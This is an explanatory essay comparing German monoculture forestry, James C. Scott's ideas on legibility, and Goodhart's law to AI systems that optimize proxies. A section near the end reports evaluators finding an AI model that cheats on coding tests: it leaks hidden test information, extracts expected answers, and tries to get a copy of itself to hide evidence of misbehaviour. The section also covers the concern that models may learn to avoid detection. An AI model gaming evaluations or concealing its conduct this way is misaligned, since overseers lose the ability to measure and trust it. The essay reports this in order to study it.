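In 2019 the agriculture minister, Julia Klöckner, held a national forest summit, and the federal and state governments agreed on aid for forest owners. When members of the Bundestag asked in 2020 what it would cost to replant the dead areas by hand, the federal government replied that the cost depended on clearing, planting methods, fences against deer and the number of seedlings that died. It added that it did not know in any detail the condition of the 245,000 hectares then listed as damaged.

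Less land was bare than many people had feared. The inventory found 95,000 hectares of temporarily treeless forest land and another 278,000 hectares of gaps within stands. On many sites, young trees were already growing under the spruces that died. In Germany as a whole, 91 percent of the young forest seeded itself, but this includes woods the dieback never touched, so it does not show how much of the cleared land owners planted.

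Natural seeding is cheap and produces trees that can cope with the spot where they sprout. But the seed comes from nearby trees, so a former spruce plantation often grows back as spruce. Planting lets the owner choose the species, but he has to pay for it, and seedlings on open ground may die in the next dry spring.

The wider dispute is about how much of the forest people should use. Alois Rainer, agriculture minister in 2026, argues that protecting the forest means using it, and wants productive mixed forests with many species. The environmental group BUND wants 15 percent of forests left without any logging and a national halt to felling in old oak woods. Peer Cyriacks of the WWF says that management made the forests vulnerable to the climate crisis. Fabian Fahl, a Left Party member of parliament, accepts Rainer's aim of mixed forests but says the government has provided far too little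 money for it.

Cyriacks is right about the spruce that foresters planted on warm, low land. He is less convincing about beech, which is native to these sites and has also suffered. Leaving forests alone would help many species that live in old and dead wood, and the inventory found a third more dead wood than in 2012. But it would not make beech or spruce more tolerant of drought. The advantage of Rainer's mixed forest is that an owner who is wrong about one species still has others.

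Owners also have to guess which trees will suit the climate at the end of the century. Foresters can fell Douglas fir, one of the quickest choices, at 61 to 80 years, so a stand planted in 2021 would be ready between 2082 and 2101. Many owners have chosen Douglas fir or silver fir. Both gained area in the inventory, and foresters hope they will replace some of the lost softwood. Researchers are also considering Atlas cedar, oriental beech, black walnut and Turkish hazel because they come from warmer or drier regions. The institute says foresters need more trials before planting these species widely, since nobody yet knows how they would spread or affect native wildlife.

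## How did the forestry story reach AI safety?

The forestry story seems to have reached people who worry about AI mainly through book reviews and blog posts. It appears to be rare in technical research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. Readers often separated the story from the idea of legibility in Scott's book. Some took up legibility and left out the forest, while others retold the forest story as a short anecdote and dropped many of Scott's qualifications.

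### An economist compares Scott with Hayek

The economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999) reviewed the book in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, written for a journal of the Austrian school, the tradition of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek. He admired the book but thought Scott had repeated Hayek's case against central planning without noticing. He found six references to Hayek in the index and none to Mises.

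Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows a little about their own circumstances, and that a planning board could never collect it all. He called even a full inventory of the materials and equipment in a single plant "a somewhat comic fiction."

This reading fits Scott's Tanzanian farmers better than his German forest. The farmers knew things about their fields that officials did not. But part of what the foresters missed, such as the old root channels in wet clay, was hidden in the soil, and there is no sign that villagers knew about it either. So giving villagers more say would not necessarily have warned anyone about the second crop.

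DeLong retells the forest story fairly fully, including that owners profited for "the first century or so", but he repeats Scott's mistaken use of *Waldsterben* for what followed. He then asks why Scott chose this case instead of England, where farmers of the agricultural revolution had learned by systematic experiment how to rotate crops and feed the soil. His answer is that Scott thought the foresters' mistake was typical of twentieth-century states. The forest case alone cannot show that, because anyone looking for a failed plan can find one.

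### Legibility becomes a general recipe

Venkatesh Rao's essay *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* (2010), published on his blog Ribbonfarm, popularized the idea among people who write about technology. Rao condensed James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* into a seven-step "recipe for failure". A planner looks at something complicated, fails to understand it, and blames it for being irrational. The planner then imagines a tidy replacement, mistakes the tidiness for reason, imposes the replacement by force, and watches it fail.

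Scott held that a full disaster requires four conditions together. Rao instead calls the failure a basic fault of human thinking that can occur in any period and under any ideology. He suspects that it helped bring down the Roman Empire, and he sees it in companies and in people who try to fix their lives with a formula. This makes the idea easy to apply to software or AI, but it drops most of Scott's limits.

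Rao gives the forest one paragraph. He writes that the state replaced diverse forests with orderly stands and that the resulting catastrophes "were inevitable". He does not mention that the first crop succeeded. He says of such schemes in general that the "imagined improvements are not realized", but in Germany many of them were, at least in timber.

Rao grants that the process does not always end in disaster. Standard time zones and the metric system also replaced local arrangements, but they greatly benefited railways and long-distance trade.

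Some of his readers were also rationalists, members of an online community centered on the forum LessWrong and interested in clear reasoning and the risks of AI. In August 2011 Gwern, a pseudonymous writer well known on LessWrong, left a long comment sorting the Byzantine Empire's institutions into legible ones, such as its taxes, and illegible ones, such as its alliances.

In 2016 Rao's blog published an essay that connected legibility to Goodhart's law. In *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, Manheim (2016) refers to a "recipe for failure", apparently Rao's, and tries to explain in more detail why imposing a simple measure on a complex system goes wrong. He gives three reasons: a single number leaves out most of what is going on, it does not show what causes what, and people start to treat it as if it were the thing they cared about.

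He illustrates the second reason with two university statistics courses. Grades in the first course predict grades in the second because both depend on how much the students have learned. An administrator who wants better results in the second course might therefore raise everyone's grades in the first. But the students would know no more than before, so they would do no better in the second course. The essay does not mention the forest.

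Manheim later wrote a paper about AI with Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which optimizing a metric too hard makes things worse. This is the clearest link between James C. Scott's vocabulary and technical work on AI goals, but it depends on one author's interests, and the paper is about measurement, not forestry.

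Readers can still learn how Goodhart's law connects to machine learning without encountering the forestry story. The blog post *David Manheim on Goodhart's Law* (2024) describes how its writer read an essay on overfitting by the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, looked up Goodhart's law on Wikipedia, and found Manheim's essay there.

### Scott Alexander's review

The best-known retelling among rationalists is probably by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander's *Book Review* (16 March 2017) opens with a joke about Enlightenment thinkers who clear away every forest and plant identical spruces in a grid. In his telling, this "went poorly", the trees were stunted after a generation, and everyone involved got promoted. He then tells the same joke about cities, collective farms and resettled villages.

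By the end of the review, Alexander is much less sure. He says Scott "basically admits to stacking the dice". Old unplanned cities had life expectancies in the forties because disease spread easily. Scientific farming and the Green Revolution saved millions of lives, and standard measures stopped local lords from changing the units whenever it suited them. He adds, "Even modern timber farms seem pretty successful", and wonders what is left of Scott's case.

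This concession undercuts Alexander's opening, which says that spruce planted in rows grew stunted after one generation. Several thousand words later, he says that much the same kind of forestry now works. He offers no evidence on timber, but the records from South Australia and Brazil largely support him.

Alexander also doubts that the argument extends beyond farming. He accepts that each farmer eventually learns to farm his own land, but sees "a sleight of hand" in moving from there to the claim that whole societies arrive at good customs the same way. He worries that many competing people might just as easily cause a disaster that none of them wanted.

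Alexander also finds it hard to know when to apply the lesson. The story of wise peasants and foolish experts fits Tanzania, but someone could just as easily tell it about parents who refuse vaccines, where the experts are right. Japan's Meiji government changed almost everything at once in the nineteenth century, and he considers it a great success.

Alexander ends by asking what the book means for the rationalists. He doubts that general reasoning skills can beat practical experience where people have had centuries to gather it, so he is wary of rationalist self-help. He is more hopeful about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, because no one has traditional expertise in dealing with it that newcomers might disregard. He draws a lesson about when to trust experts and does not present the forest as a model of an AI that optimizes a proxy.

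The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, including by funding AI safety. A post there reprints the first and last parts of the review, but its only comment is an automatic summary. The book was familiar enough on LessWrong that Alexander addressed his closing remarks to the community there, but it is unclear how often its members later retold the forestry story.

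Critics also used Scott's book against the rationalists. The economist Glen Weyl opened his essay *Why I Am Not a Technocrat* with a summary of it and criticized the rationalists for trusting their models too much. Alexander replied in January 2021 that everyone cites the same three failures: Soviet collective farms, Brasília, and Robert Moses, who built New York's highways. He asked whether the book was a collection of "rare man-bites-dog style cases". DeLong had asked a similar question in 1999.

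The forest opens both Scott's book and Alexander's review, but it is not among those three examples. An unofficial index to Alexander's later blog lists seven posts from January 2021 to January 2026 that mention *Seeing Like A State*. None of the passages it quotes is about forestry.

### Programmers and page views

Software developers connected the forest to proxies more directly. In July 2017, Kelly Sutton's blog published a review of the book, also called *Seeing Like a State*. The review reports that three unrelated talks at Deconstruct, a software conference, had mentioned the book, and it compares the forest to a website optimized too far for one number, such as page views.

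The podcast Oddly Influenced, which applies ideas from other fields to software, covered the book in the episode *James C. Scott's Seeing Like a State, part one*. The host warns programmers that they have a small version of the planner's power. If a company requires its staff to use an app, the programmer's design decisions become part of how those people work.

He also distinguishes two attitudes to the villagers' loss of grazing. A Prussian official would have thought it was not his concern, while a high modernist would have told the villagers they were wrong to want the grazing. The first attitude fits the foresters fairly well.

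### What the retellings left out

The podcast includes more of Scott's account than most retellings do. The host describes the excellent first harvest, the nesting boxes and the ant colonies. He says that modern societies need simplifications to work well, and admits that he does not know how good modern foresters have become. But he says the next harvest was down 20 to 30 percent, whereas Plochmann gave that figure for the loss over two or three generations.

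The table compares Scott's account with Alexander's opening and a more recent retelling in *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026), a review article that applies concepts from anthropology to AI.

| Scott's account | Alexander's opening | Schmer-Galunder |
|---|---|---|
| The first crop was a great success for the foresters | Left out | Kept: timber and revenue rose |
| Foresters first planted spruce to restore overused woodland | Left out | Left out |
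| Pure spruce lost 20 to 30 percent of its yield over two or three generations | Stunted trees after one generation | "Catastrophic" harm after several generations, without a figure |
| Nobody ever carried out the plan in full | Left out | Left out |
| Stands of a single species also occur in nature | Left out | Left out: diverse systems are more resilient "everywhere in nature" |
| Disaster needs four conditions together | Left out here, but explained at the end of the review | Left out |

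All the changes make the foresters look more foolish or the harm look larger. This could have happened without anyone intending it. Alexander and Rao each spent only a paragraph or two on the forest and wanted an example of failure, so they left out whatever complicated it.

Alexander's omission of the first crop does the most to weaken the story as a warning about proxies. If the spruces had done badly from the start, foresters would have had an obvious reason to stop. He also says that an intact forest might be more productive than a grid of spruce. That is wrong for timber on good spruce land, but it could be right if "productive" includes game, fodder and everything else villagers took from the woods.

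### Which AI papers use the forest?

Schmer-Galunder's article uses the whole story in an argument about AI. She begins with model collapse, in which AI models trained on the output of earlier models lose more of the variety in the original data with each round. She then tells the story of the forest and concludes that "optimizing complex systems around reductive metrics destroys the conditions that sustain them".

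She uses the case to warn about both proxies and uniformity. She criticizes "thin alignment", which means optimizing AI for signals such as people's observed behaviour, without the context that gives it meaning. She also worries about uniformity because most training data is in English and a single way of thinking may crowd out the rest. These problems can occur separately. A developer could train a model on writing from every culture and still reward it for a poor proxy, or could choose a good goal and still end up with everybody using the same model.

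The forestry evidence supports her second warning less firmly than she suggests, because Germany's pine plantations have recently fared better than its ash, which grows in mixed woods.

She also comes closest to warning about AI's builders as planners. She asks whether machine learning researchers should have the authority to define human values for societies they do not belong to, and wants the affected communities to have more of that power.

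Other AI papers that cite Scott use only his term "legibility". The earliest one covered here, *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020), describes machine learning as a tool for making people readable to those in power. Its examples of legibility are land tenure and naming customs, not trees. Facial recognition lets officials identify strangers in a crowd, as a register of surnames let them identify strangers in a village.

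This changes what counts as an attack. Security researchers usually try to protect machine learning systems from people who want to fool them. Albert and colleagues point out that the person trying to fool a facial recognition system may be a peaceful protester, and that the system cannot tell a protester in a mask from a bank robber. They sketch an arms race:

1. Protesters wear masks, and the state trains its system to recognize partly covered faces.
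2. Protesters wear clothing with patterns that confuse the system, and the state uses newly published security tools to resist them.
3. Protesters put on specially printed glasses, and the state stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk.

At each step, researchers who only meant to make the system more reliable have helped the state watch people. Scott makes a related point about cities, where a district that outsiders cannot navigate without a guide gives its residents some protection.

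In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue for more legibility. One of them, Joel Leibo, works at Google DeepMind, so a researcher at a leading AI laboratory has used Scott's concept, though the paper explains it without the forest. They argue that large institutions and online platforms cannot register what matters to people because they work with bare numbers. A music service can count how often someone plays a song but cannot tell whether they play it at work or with friends. A hospital can record how long a patient stayed but not whether the treatment lets them live the life they want.

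Kommers and colleagues take their remedy from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who called for "thick description", an account of what people do that includes what it means to them. A thick description of a wink explains whether it was a signal, a twitch or a joke, rather than recording only that an eyelid closed. Until recently only people could write such descriptions, so producing them was too slow for a system with millions of users. The researchers propose that language models could do part of the work.

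Schmer-Galunder also starts from Scott and Geertz but is much more wary of the result. She wants to protect the things in human life that "resist optimization", possibly by keeping some of them out of the system altogether.

None of these papers is a technical study of how to train or test an aligned model. Three papers are also a very small sample, and a systematic search might find the forestry example in more places.

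The disagreement between Albert and colleagues and Kommers and colleagues depends on what was wrong with legibility. Richer descriptions are an improvement if the trouble is that official records leave too much out, but they could make things worse if the trouble is that powerful people use the records against those they describe. Scott makes both complaints, and the history of the forest has examples of both. A better yield table might have warned foresters about second crops on wet clay, but a fuller record of village life might only have helped officials enforce the ban on grazing.

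## How well does the forest fit an AI system that optimizes a proxy?

The German case can be compared to AI in two ways. In the first, the AI system is like the forester, who pursues one number and changes the world to raise it. This comparison fits fairly well. In the second, the developer is like the forester and the AI system is like the forest, since the developer scores the system and trains it until the score improves. This comparison fits badly because a trained system, unlike a spruce, can sometimes act to change its own score.

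### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law failures into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones, according to how the link between measure and goal breaks. The forest is a good example of extremal and causal failure, a weaker example of regressional failure, and hardly an example of adversarial failure.

Regressional failure can happen with any imperfect measure, because picking the highest scorers also picks those whose scores happen to be too high. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team by height alone, which will probably produce a better team than picking at random but won't get the best players. A forest stand's growth depends on the weather as well as the land. If a forester judged his land by his best stands, some of them would have grown well only because of wet years, and the next crop there would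 tend to disappoint him even if the soil hadn't changed. This may explain some complaints about second crops.

Such errors usually make a choice less good than it looked without making it harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines when they do cause harm, in a model where the measure equals the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the damage is slight. If very large errors are common enough, the options with the highest scores can get worse as their scores rise. On good spruce land, this did not happen with spruce before 2018. Spruce has some of the highest figures in the yield tables and also the largest rare losses to storms and beetles, but until then those losses were too small to cancel its lead.

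Extremal failure happens when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which it used to track the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give two reasons why the link can break there. People may have simplified the relationship, leaving out terms that are too small to notice in ordinary cases. For example, foresters stretched what they knew about spruce, a mountain tree, when they planted it on low, warm land. Or the world may work differently past some boundary. Bark beetles, for example, kill mostly weak trees until there are enough beetles to overwhelm healthy ones. *Embedded Agency* notes that such sudden changes make extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure.

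Causal failure happens when people's own actions break the link between a proxy and their goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of using a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be entirely correct, but building many windmills in one place slows the wind. Of the kinds of failure, this one most closely matches the second crop on wet clay. The first spruces did grow as well as foresters recorded, but they depended on root channels left by the old broadleaf trees. Replacing those trees with spruce removed the source of the channels, so the recorded growth was no longer a good guide to how the next crop would grow.

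*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a causal failure in AI. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second program that predicts how good people would find an answer. If better answers tend to be longer because they are more informative, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the language model will then write longer answers that are no better. Site class misled in the same way in South Australia, where better management moved the same sand into higher classes.

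Adversarial failure requires someone else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the supposed case of officials in colonial India who paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill. Trees don't respond to rewards, and although beetles benefit from pure stands, they would attack them with or without a yield table. People had more opportunity to game the measures. Brandis suspected his Burmese subordinates of inventing their tree counts, and a German guard who got into trouble for an untidy beat had a reason to make it look tidy. But neither example does much to explain why the second crop grew badly.

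### Wood, undergrowth and soil

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of what happens when a proxy leaves things out. Their main character is a robot, meaning any AI system, that changes the world for a person. The model has four parts:

- The world has several attributes, and the person wants more of each.
- The robot's goal, the proxy, counts only some of them.
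- A shared limit on resources means that the attributes cannot all rise together for ever.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.

The robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could still raise the proxy by giving up a little of one of those attributes and using the freed resources to increase something the proxy counts.

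The paper's example is a website that ranks videos or posts. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the proxy. The same arithmetic works for a forest with three attributes: wood, undergrowth (which stands for fodder, berries and wildlife) and soil. The forest's value is the sum of the three scores. No score can fall below zero, and the squares of the scores can add up to no more than 81. Because of the squaring, each extra unit uses up more of this limit than the last. Raising wood from 3 to 4 uses up 7 of the 81, while raising it from 8 to 9 uses up 17.

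A forester who counts only wood might take the forest through these stages:

| Wood | Undergrowth | Soil | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 15 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

At first the forester uses spare resources, so everyone gains. Then each additional unit of wood uses up undergrowth and soil worth more than the wood, and the total value ends lower than it began. If he watched only the wood yield, he would see steady success.

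Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding constant the attributes that the proxy leaves out. If the forester had to keep undergrowth and soil at 5, he could raise wood to about 5.6, for a total of about 15.6, almost exactly the best this forest allows. But he would have to know which attributes to protect, and nobody was recording root channels. They also suggest letting people change the proxy at regular intervals, which works only if the robot doesn't change the world faster than people can react.

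### Does pursuing wood always make things worse?

The model's strongest result is that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level, if two conditions hold. The first, compactness, means roughly that going too far in any direction leads either to something impossible or to something the person would hate. The second is that at least one neglected attribute can fall low enough. In the forest above, the attributes can't fall below zero and the total never falls below 9, so the loss is real but limited.

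The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong a condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm, since even the worst possible outcome can be fairly good for the person. It is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. A forest could surely go wrong even if bare rock were the worst possible outcome.

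Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best possible state keeps some of at least one thing the proxy ignores. If so, maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best state. The example meets this condition because the best forest has about 5.2 of everything.

Actual Balance requires that the world already has some of a neglected attribute, and that any state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present one. In that case, maximizing the proxy will eventually make things worse than doing nothing. The forest that starts with a total of 13 meets this condition too, because without soil its total can reach only about 12.7.

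Suppose the forester starts with a stripped heath that has no wood, 3 of undergrowth and 2 of soil, for a total of 5. If he pursues wood until nothing else is left, he still ends at 9. So the same proxy that harms a good mixed wood improves a heath. Under Neth's condition, the outcome therefore depends on what the land was like before. Anyone who uses the forest to show that optimizing a proxy leaves people worse off has to show that the spruce replaced something fairly good, but much of it replaced woodland that people had grazed, raked and overcut for generations.

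Neth also points out that the optimizer may not control everything, which might stop it from depleting the neglected attributes completely. In Germany, villagers who kept taking wood preserved some of the uses that the plan left out. But Neth thinks it unwise to rely on such luck. Storms were also outside the foresters' control, and they mostly destroyed timber without bringing back what the foresters had removed.

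### A wrong goal or a wrong picture of the forest?

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, losing soil never reduces the amount of wood, because the attributes compete for the same resources but don't otherwise affect one another. The forester can therefore keep his 9 units of wood forever. This means the model can explain what happened to the villagers but not the poor second crop.

To get one, we need to add another rule to the forest example. Suppose each crop after the first can yield at most 6 units of wood plus half the soil score left by the crop before it. A forester who doesn't know this takes 9 units from the first crop, which leaves a soil score of 0, and gets 6 units from every later crop. A forester who knows the rule but still wants only wood keeps the soil score at about 4 and gets about 8 units from every crop. After two crops, the second forester is ahead by 16 units to 15.

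A forester who only wants to grow wood keeps no undergrowth, whether or not he understands the soil. If he understands the soil, he protects it because it helps him grow wood, but he still has no reason to protect the berries and fodder. Learning more about the forest makes his model of it more accurate but doesn't change his goal.

The history contains both errors, though people who retell it often merge them. One way to tell them apart is to ask what people did once they learned what they had missed. The foresters knew that villagers were losing grazing and firewood and carried on, so this error was in their goals. Grewe's account of why the authorities favoured conifers shows that some of them even wanted to get rid of grazing. The model leaves out this motive, since its undergrowth disappears only because wood needs the resources.

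South Australia's foresters, by contrast, kept growing only pine but changed their methods once they learned that these were reducing their wood yield. Their goal had stayed the same, so the earlier mistake was in their understanding of the forest. The evidence from wet clay in Europe suggests the same kind of mistake, because foresters who wanted only timber would have had reason to avoid clogged root channels if they had known about them.

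Still, either error can cause the same damage. In the earlier Faustmann example, an owner who foresaw the poorer second crop would have let the soil decline if preventing the decline cost more than 173 euros per hectare. A worse second crop therefore doesn't prove that anyone misunderstood the soil.

Greater ability should help an AI system with only one of these errors. A system that predicts the world better should make fewer mistakes like the one on wet clay, at least in conditions resembling those it has learned from. But if its goal leaves out something people care about, better prediction helps it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. So the second crop, the best-known part of the forest story, is a poor illustration of the worry about very capable AI. The villagers' loss is a better one, although it wasn't an accident of measurement.

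### Remaking the world to fit the measure

In Scott's account, the foresters replanted the forest to resemble their tables, a step that these models mostly leave out. Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction between selecting and intervening helps explain why this mattered. A forester who uses a table to choose which existing stands to fell can suffer regressional or extremal failure. Once he clears and replants the land, he can also suffer causal failure, because his own work changes the conditions the figures were based on.

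Replanting also made the measure more accurate, because uniform stands were easier to count. A forester who compared his tables with his forest would have seen them match more closely each decade, partly because he had removed the trees that fit the tables poorly.

The nearest counterpart in AI is probably a system that ranks what people see online. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention that rankings built on engagement contribute to clickbait. People who post videos or text learn what the ranking rewards and produce more of it. The site fills with material that scores well, and the company's figures look better. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that the strongest form of the law may apply to almost any algorithm that changes the complex environment it works in, even one without machine learning. This is an inference from a very basic mathematical model, not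 a finding about real websites. The parallel is also imperfect because people who post adapt by choice, whereas foresters decided where each spruce would stand.

Companies could simplify work to make it easier to measure, as the German foresters did with their forests. For example, a company that uses an AI agent to handle complaints might replace open-ended letters with a menu of ten problems so that it can count how many the agent solves. Customers whose problem isn't on the menu would give up. The agent's success rate would rise, but the figures would leave out those customers. This could happen even if the AI had no bad intentions and was not very capable.

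### When the thing being scored can cheat

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left adversarial failure out of its results because the AI models it studied were too weak to manipulate their scores. It warned that stronger models might do so, and by 2026 some had.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

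METR found more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

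The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. When METR counted them as failures, its usual practice, the estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was above 270 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

METR's findings call for some caution. METR says the wording of its prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and its post does not trace the behaviour to a particular part of Sol's training. OpenAI also had to approve the post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. But *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in coding agents whose users judge progress by a visible score and keep asking for a higher one. In a preliminary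 task, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both exploited the answer labels. Such a user resembles a finance minister who looks only at revenue, although the minister's revenue did come from real wood.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention that AI researchers distinguish negative side effects from reward hacking. Negative side effects happen when designers leave out something that matters, while reward hacking means exploiting a loophole in the way the goal is specified. The German forest is a good example of the first and a poor one of the second. The foresters got the timber they measured, and the harm appeared elsewhere or later. A tree could do nothing to change the result when a forester measured its wood in a barrel, but Sol could get a passing score without doing the work that the score was meant to show.

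This difference also affects how to interpret a drop in observed problems. If a forester finds fewer sick trees than last year, the trees haven't learned to hide their symptoms, although extra nitrogen in the rain may be masking damage to the soil. METR can't assume the same about AI models. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show much less bad behaviour, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It says ordinary testing before release cannot settle the question, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

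## What changes when the result arrives a century late?

An AI developer can learn within days that a change was a mistake, but a German forester who planted spruce on an 80-year rotation at age 25 would have been 105 when it was felled. Some of the foresters' errors lasted as long as they did only because nobody could see them yet, so the comparison with AI depends partly on whether any mistakes in machine learning take as long to appear.

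### How many results has one site given?

Suppose foresters first planted spruce on a site in 1800. On an 80-year rotation, they would have felled the first crop in 1880 and the second in 1960, and the third would still be standing in 2026. On a 120-year rotation, they would have felled only one crop, in 1920. After more than two centuries, they would have one or two complete crops to judge by, and they need two to tell whether the second was worse than the first.

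The crops also grew under different conditions. While the first was growing, villagers still raked litter and burned wood for heat. By the time foresters felled the second, people burned coal, and sawmills paid for different kinds of timber. According to *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870*, carbon dioxide rose from 295 parts per million in 1900 to about 390 in 2010, and the nitrogen reaching each hectare of Central Europe rose from about 2.5 kilograms a year to more than 9.

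Foresters learn more from a whole district than from a single site. In a normal forest of 80 hectares, they fell one hectare every year, so they get a new result every year. But each result reflects a decision made 80 years earlier.

Wiedemann's study of Saxony's spruce compared the height growth of stands established between 1700 and 1730 with that of the next crop, which dated from 1825 to 1845, and found a drop of two site classes. He published this in 1923, some 80 to 100 years after foresters planted the second crop.

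Heinrich Cotta described this problem a century before Wiedemann. The preface to his silviculture textbook, reprinted in English as *Cotta's Preface* (1902), gives three reasons why forestry was "still so backward". The first is the long time wood takes to grow, which he said leads foresters to prescribe practices that are "good only for a time" and later do harm. He also complained that foresters who practised much wrote little, so their best experience died with them. *Forest and Woodland*, from German History in Documents and Images, dates another passage of the preface to 1816.

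### A forecast to the cubic foot

Foresters made very long forecasts anyway. Cronjäger's *Bäume für das neue Jahrtausend* ("Trees for the new millennium") examines a plan that Claës Wilhelm Gyldén, the director of Finland's land survey, published in an 1853 textbook. Gyldén followed German models, including Hartig and Cotta. Under a 1763 forest plan for the duchy of Saxe-Weimar, some trees were already expected to stand for 150 years, and nineteenth-century plans covered up to 200 years.

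Gyldén's map divides one block of forest into sixteen areas. Crews were to fell and replant one area every ten years, so they would return to the start after 160 years. His tables list the age of the trees in each area, the number of pines, spruces and birches, the timber that thinning would yield, and the total. For the last area, which was due for felling between 2004 and 2013, the total is 1,018,554 cubic feet.

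An error of 5 percent would change that total by about 51,000 cubic feet, so most of its digits are meaningless. Part of the land he reserved for the last period was a stony hill, recently burned for farming, with some birch and pine. The forecast depended on this hill carrying timber for 160 years without a serious fire or storm, and on nobody grazing animals there or burning the trees again to grow grain. Some Scandinavian communities lived partly from such fields until the early twentieth century. Finland had a severe famine in 1856, three years after the book came out.

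Cronjäger argues that the exaggerated precision gave the plan authority. That seems right, but the distant figures probably did little harm by themselves. An owner needed to know what to cut this decade and could recalculate the rest later. The ban on burning, however, affected people immediately. The forecast is also hard to check against the real forest, because Gyldén gave the location only as "N." and seems to have meant the forecast as a teaching example.

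### How foresters tried to learn faster

Foresters had three main ways to avoid waiting a century. The oldest was to compare stands of different ages, as they did to make yield tables. This works only if young stands grow as the old ones did. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* found that growth and standing timber on its plots after 1960 exceeded the range of the standard tables by 50 to 100 percent.

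Permanent trial plots were slower but more reliable. Several German states founded forest research stations from about 1870, and in September 1872 representatives of seven states set up an association to run trials by common rules (FVA, 2022). Researchers number the trees on a plot and measure them every 3 to 15 years, including those they remove. Pretzsch, in *Langfristige Ertragskundliche Versuchsflächen in Wäldern* ("Long-term growth and yield plots in forests"), counts 934 plots in Bavaria alone, and the oldest have been observed for more than 150 years. After felling a plot, researchers try to replant it with seed from the same trees and repeat the treatment. These repeated crops helped overturn the belief that a site stays the same. *Long-Term Growth Trends of 18 Native and Non-Native Tree Species* uses data from plots in Brandenburg that go back to 1878.

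Foresters who measure a trial every few years get partial results long before felling, but these can be misleading. In a Bavarian trial planted in 1927, pines from Bamberg seed grew less than pines from two other places until they were about 50 years old, and then overtook them. A researcher who stopped measuring in 1970 would have recommended the wrong seed.

Neighbouring plots share the same weather, so they are good for comparing two treatments even while the climate changes. But the result of the comparison can also change over time. On the long-term plots, spruce grew 10 percent more wood in 2000 than in 1960, while beech grew 30 percent more. In the earlier example from Pretzsch, beech produced 60 percent as much as spruce. If that had been the ratio in 1960, these changes would have raised it to about 71 percent by 2000. An old trial can therefore exaggerate the present advantage of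 spruce even if its measurements were correct.

The newest method is the growth simulator, a computer program that calculates how trees grow under conditions the user sets. A forester can simulate a century in an afternoon and try weather that has never occurred. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* tested a simulator called BALANCE, which models the biological processes inside trees. The researchers first changed only the climate, replacing that of 1901–1930 with that of 1981–2010. The simulated forests then held less wood, especially the spruce, whereas the real plots held more. When the researchers also added the changes in air chemistry, simulated growth rose, as it had on the plots.

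A simulator that left out one influence got the direction of the change wrong. The researchers found the error by comparing its results with more than a century of measurements. Anyone using a simulator to choose trees for 2100 has no such measurements to compare it with. Even the researchers' measurements can't be used to check predictions about storms or bark beetles, because the study left out plots damaged by either.

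### Does machine learning have the same delay?

During ordinary training, an AI developer gets scores almost immediately, while a forester on an 80-year rotation who made a choice in 1800 had to wait until 1880 to find out whether it raised the yield. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and adjusts the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely. If one round took ten seconds, the model would go through 8,640 rounds in a day. The same number of forest rotations would take about 690,000 years.

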